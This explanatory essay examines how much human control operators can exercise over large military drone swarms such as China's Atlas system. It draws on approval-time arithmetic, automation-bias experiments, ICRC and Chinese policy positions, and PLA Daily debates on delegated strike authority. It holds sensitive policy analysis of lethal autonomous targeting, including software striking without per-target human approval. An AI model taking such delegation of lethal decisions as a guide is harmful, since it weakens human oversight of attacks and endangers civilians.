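Even a very poor input device can direct a complicated swarm if the system has enough autonomy. *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues, 2022) describes an American system that needs only two mental commands. The operator imagines bending the left or right wrist, and software detects which from the EEG.

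The swarm can form 60 regular polygons, which differ in horizontal position (five options), vertical position (two), number of sides (three) and size (two). The polygons have a fixed order, sorted like words in a dictionary, with horizontal position compared first and size last.

If the robots have formed a large pentagon and the operator wants a small triangle in the same place, the first property that differs is the number of sides. Shapes with fewer sides come earlier in the order, so the operator imagines bending the left wrist to signal "earlier". The software updates its estimate, and the robots form the shape it guesses next.

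Because EEG decoding makes mistakes, the software never completely rules out a polygon. Each one starts with a probability of 1/60. If the decoder is wrong 10% of the time and the first answer is "earlier", the first 30 polygons share 90% of the probability, or 3% each. The next guess is the median, the polygon at which the running total passes 50%, which in this case is the 17th.

Picking one of 60 polygons takes log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, or six binary answers if none are wrong. By the formula for information per selection, an answer with a 10% chance of error conveys about 0.53 bits, so the operator needs about 11 answers. With a 20% chance of error, an answer conveys 0.28 bits and the operator needs about 21.

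The number of robots does not appear in this calculation. A computer broadcasts the desired shape to the whole swarm, and each robot adjusts its position by coordinating with its neighbours. A swarm of 10 robots needs the same 5.9 bits as a swarm of 200, because the dictionary and the robots' control software supply the rest of the detail.

To check whether people can learn the order, Canal and colleagues asked 150 people online to compare 150 pairs of polygons each, and the median accuracy was 99.3%. Participants had a reference chart and answered by clicking, so this tested the dictionary and not the EEG. The team also tried the full system on virtual and real swarms and regards the results as a proof of concept.

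The same method cannot convey a separate judgement on each target. If an operator may attack or spare each of 96 vehicles, there are 2⁹⁶ possible decisions, or about 8 × 10²⁸, and a dictionary of 60 entries covers almost none of them. It could include "attack every launcher" but might have no entry for sparing launcher 17. Expressing any combination takes 96 bits if attacking and sparing are equally likely, which means about 181 answers if 10% of answers are wrong. At one answer every six seconds, this would take 18 minutes.

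The method also depends on trial and error. If a triangle is in the wrong place, the operator loses a few seconds and corrects it with the next answer. A swarm can't try out an attack in this way, although software could show the proposed attack on a screen first.

Even 96 bits would encode only the operator's decisions. To make those decisions, the operator needs information from the swarm, such as video of each vehicle and of anyone standing near it.

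### Ten seconds per target

An Atlas command vehicle can control 96 drones. If each drone has its own target and an operator needs ten seconds to look at a target and approve or reject it, reviewing all 96 takes 16 minutes. Reviewing 200 targets takes just over 33 minutes.

Ten seconds per approval is an assumption, and an operator might need several minutes to judge a doubtful vehicle in a village. There can also be fewer targets than drones. If four drones attack each target, 96 drones need only 24 approvals, which take four minutes at ten seconds each.

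Two Swarm-2 vehicles would launch all 96 drones in 2 minutes and 21 seconds. One operator could approve only 14 targets in that time, so approving 96 targets, one for each drone, would take seven operators.

Chinese military writers are aware of this pressure. PLA Daily (2021), the army's newspaper, reported that the time from observing a target to acting on it fell from about three days in the Gulf War in 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. It said that by the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find and strike targets almost in real time, which makes 16 or 33 minutes look very slow.

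However, those minutes cover 96 or 200 decisions of only ten seconds each. According to NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, which relays a New York Times report, Ukraine's Delta battlefield software has cut the time needed to plan and carry out a drone strike to between three and five minutes. A ten-second approval would be 3% to 6% of that. Approval becomes a bottleneck when one person has to judge many targets at once, as in the saturation attacks that Wang Yunfei expects from Atlas.

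Much of the delay in existing forces comes from relaying information by hand rather than from exercising judgement. In War on the Rocks' *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, an American soldier describes paratroopers who copied coordinates from drone video into notebooks and read them out through several command posts. He wants software to do this work while trained operators stay responsible for lethal decisions.

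### Limits set before the attack

Some governments, lawyers and officers think that a commander can have enough control by setting limits in advance on the type of target, the area and the time. In the valley, the order might permit attacks on rocket launchers north of the river for the next 20 minutes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross supports part of this view. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the Committee does not require a person to approve every target. It recommends limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and restricting use to situations without civilians. But in addition to these limits, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and for supervision that lets a person intervene and switch the weapon off.

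China's official position requires less. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, China described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. A swarm that software directs from search to strike would fall outside this description if an operator could recall it. In a 2022 paper, China called autonomous weapons acceptable if, among other conditions, people can suspend them at any time. Revocation is therefore the most important of the five questions when judging a Chinese swarm by China's own standard, and the accounts of Atlas and the 200-drone test leave it unanswered.

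PLA Daily (2019) argued more philosophically that intelligent weapons transfer part of the human role into the weapon rather than reduce it. This is partly right. A commander who sets limits exercises judgement, with time to think and perhaps legal advice, and the limits still apply after jamming cuts the link. Commanders have also long ordered artillery fire on places they could not see.

How well the limits work depends on the recognition software and on who else is in the area, so an order that is defensible in an empty desert would be reckless on a busy road, even with the same software. Suppose the valley contains five launchers and 300 other vehicles, and the software finds every launcher but also mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. On average, the swarm would attack five launchers and three other vehicles, so more than a third of its attacks would be wrong. With only ten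 other vehicles, it would make such a mistake about once in ten missions.

A short time limit helps when the commander's knowledge of the valley goes out of date, but not when the commander has misjudged the software. A commander who sees "launcher, 99%" cannot tell how the software would score a lorry carrying pipes. PLA Daily warned in November 2026 that intelligent technology has not removed uncertainty from command but embedded it in every link of the chain, where it is harder to see.

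An operator who sets limits in advance has little to do during the attack. But automation bias, or over-reliance on software, can affect the order itself if the commander trusts a claimed recognition rate and sets the limits too wide. Operators with little to do may also lose track of the situation.

### A person's judgement on each target

Other researchers want a person to judge each target or attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Staying in the loop* (2016), distinguishes five levels of control, ordered from the most human control to the least. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, software lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects a target and a person approves it. At the fourth, software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, software selects a target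 and attacks without human involvement.

If armed, the Wuhan system would be at the second of these levels. Atlas would be at the third if someone approved the strike off camera, and at the fifth if nobody did.

The best argument for individual judgement is that a person may notice something the software has no category for, such as an ambulance in the case of the Wuhan detector. The law of war also requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. That balance changes when a bus pulls up beside the truck, and a limit written an hour earlier cannot reflect that change.

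The main difficulty is that people tend to accept what software proposes, which is why Sharkey objects to mere approval. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

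If software wrongly proposed 10 of 200 targets, and operators followed wrong advice as often as those students did, they would approve six or seven of the ten. Requiring their approval would prevent only the other three or four wrongful attacks. Trained soldiers might do better than students, though they would have less time and more at stake.

A Chinese exercise shows a similar habit without any machine advice. PLA Daily reported in July 2026 that a unit lost because it unthinkingly based decisions on wrong information about the enemy, which a neighbouring unit had posted on a shared network. Its commander concluded that units should not accept shared information passively. A swarm console displays the same kind of shared information, and an operator with ten seconds has little chance to question it.

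The order in which the operator sees things could reduce the bias. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes a Ukrainian operator with thirty live video feeds in Delta. Software flags a probable vehicle in one of them, and a person reviews the image and classifies the object before publishing it to other units. Naming the object requires more attention than pressing "approve". The published record includes the image, the source and the user's handle, so others can check the classification and see who made it.

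### The engineers' case for the mission level

Many engineers think that human cognitive limits leave a person only one workable role, directing the mission. The Beihang team drew this conclusion from its search experiment, and Wang Yunfei gave a similar reason for Atlas's autonomy. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, writing for the UN's disarmament institute, also consider it impossible to control each robot directly, though they were discussing control of the robots, not the choice of targets.

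PLA Daily (2023) described a version of this role for mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It said the uncrewed vehicles should keep formation and avoid threats by themselves while carrying out task orders from the crewed ones. The newspaper admitted that uncrewed platforms were not yet intelligent enough for this.

Experiments have measured operators' cognitive limits in work close to targeting. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 members of the US Navy to redirect missiles in flight to new targets in a simulation. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which flew themselves. With 16, performance and situational awareness fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance suffers once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

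If each approval takes ten seconds, a limit of 70% allows about four approvals a minute. Approving 96 targets would then take 23 minutes instead of 16, and approving 200 would take almost 48.

These results rule out one person carefully judging a hundred targets at once, but the navy personnel could handle a smaller number, and a force can add people or spread the attack over time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) reported that Delta supports the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day. Spending ten seconds on each would take about five and a half hours of work a day, shared among everyone who uses the system. Those targets appear over a whole day and along a long front, so judging them is much easier than judging targets in a saturation attack.

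The workload argument also depends on reviewing being a burden, but operators in the disaster-rescue trials by Ji and colleagues reported less workload with the review than without it, though this may not hold for a swarm of more than three drones. The commander in DARPA's OFFSET exercise had no steering to do but was still overloaded at times, according to the workload estimate. Moving a person to the mission level reduces the work but does not guarantee spare attention for targets.

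Whether an operator freed from steering can judge targets depends on how many attacks a force wants to make at once. A force that insists on 96 simultaneous strikes with one operator is choosing mission-level control, not being forced into it by the limits of the human brain.

### Whether the operator has authority to decide

An operator with good video, enough time and a working "reject" button may still need permission to use it. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (November 2026) described a debate in PLA Daily over how much frontline commanders may decide. It drew partly on the South China Morning Post, which counted at least four articles since 30 July.

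The July article promoted mission command, in which a superior states the objective and subordinates choose the method. It argued that dispersed units that receive no orders from above must decide for themselves within their superior's intent. On 18 October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They proposed that a front-line unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow afterwards.

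The October article limits the idea. PLA Daily's summary makes "dynamic authorisation" conditional on centralised, unified command, and DroneXL reports that strategic and campaign-level operations would stay centralised. Writing in PLA Daily in June, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao had similarly argued for balance, warning commanders with detailed information not to interfere so much that they stifle their subordinates' initiative.

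On 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute cited Delta as an example, writing that Ukrainian troops can strike without asking for approval again if the target is inside their assigned area and they already have the authority. They argued that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower."

The people in the Ukrainian unit look at the target before they fire. A PLA commander who set limits in advance would also give a swarm an area and a prior authorisation, but recognition software would then make the delegated decision. Authority that widens automatically under threat would be especially risky in a machine, since jamming or a false alarm could trigger it. AVIC's 2018 design, in which drones gain autonomy when the link fails, already contained a rule of this kind.

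Opinions differ on how far the PLA is changing. A RAND report, as the Royal Australian Air Force summarises it, warns that the PLA may be moving towards mission command. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, it is critical to the PLA's idea of battlefield execution that front-line commanders plan their own measures under higher-level objectives. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the American research institute ISW, finds instead that the PLA's culture discourages deviation from high-level directives, and counts more than 100 officials expelled in the purges since 2022. An operator who fears punishment for a wrong decision may prefer to follow the software's proposal because that is easier to defend than rejecting it.

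The reported training suggests cautious delegation. Chinascope's *PLA Trains Lower-Echelon Commanders in Joint-Operations Leadership* describes a battalion-level commander who directed coordinated strikes in an online exercise, as part of a programme that also addresses poor fire-control decisions. PLA Daily reported in June 2026 that an air force regiment had put sergeants in charge of "modules", such as missile launching. Officers now state the core task, and the sergeants decide on mobilisation, movement, camouflage and equipment withdrawal. The article does not list opening fire among the sergeants' decisions. Superiors rejected one sergeant's first movement plan because he had thought only about operating the equipment.

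The PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, insists that a human decides. Lim (2026) examined this claim in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. According to tportal's *Nešto se čudno događa u vrhu kineske vojske*, he drew on more than 145,000 PLA Daily texts from 2018 to mid-2026 and selected about 57,000 on AI, command and party control. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN reports that the number of texts affirming the commander's right to the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

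The count measures what the newspaper prints, not what units do. It also concerns the commander, who may be several levels above the person at the console. DroneXL notes that a PLA commander shares responsibility with a political commissar and that the unit's party committee supervises important decisions. Lim sees a further problem in the purges, which have removed experienced commanders. In UNIAN's summary of his argument, the purges also give officers a reason to hide bad news, so military AI would work from distorted data.

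If a swarm operator had to pass each target up through three levels of command, and each level took 30 seconds, a target would take 100 seconds instead of ten, and 96 targets handled one after another would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The PLA could avoid this delay by giving the operator authority over each target, by having a commander approve a whole list at once, or by authorising the swarm before launch. The accounts of Atlas and the 200-drone test do not include the operator's rank or who had to give permission before a drone could strike.
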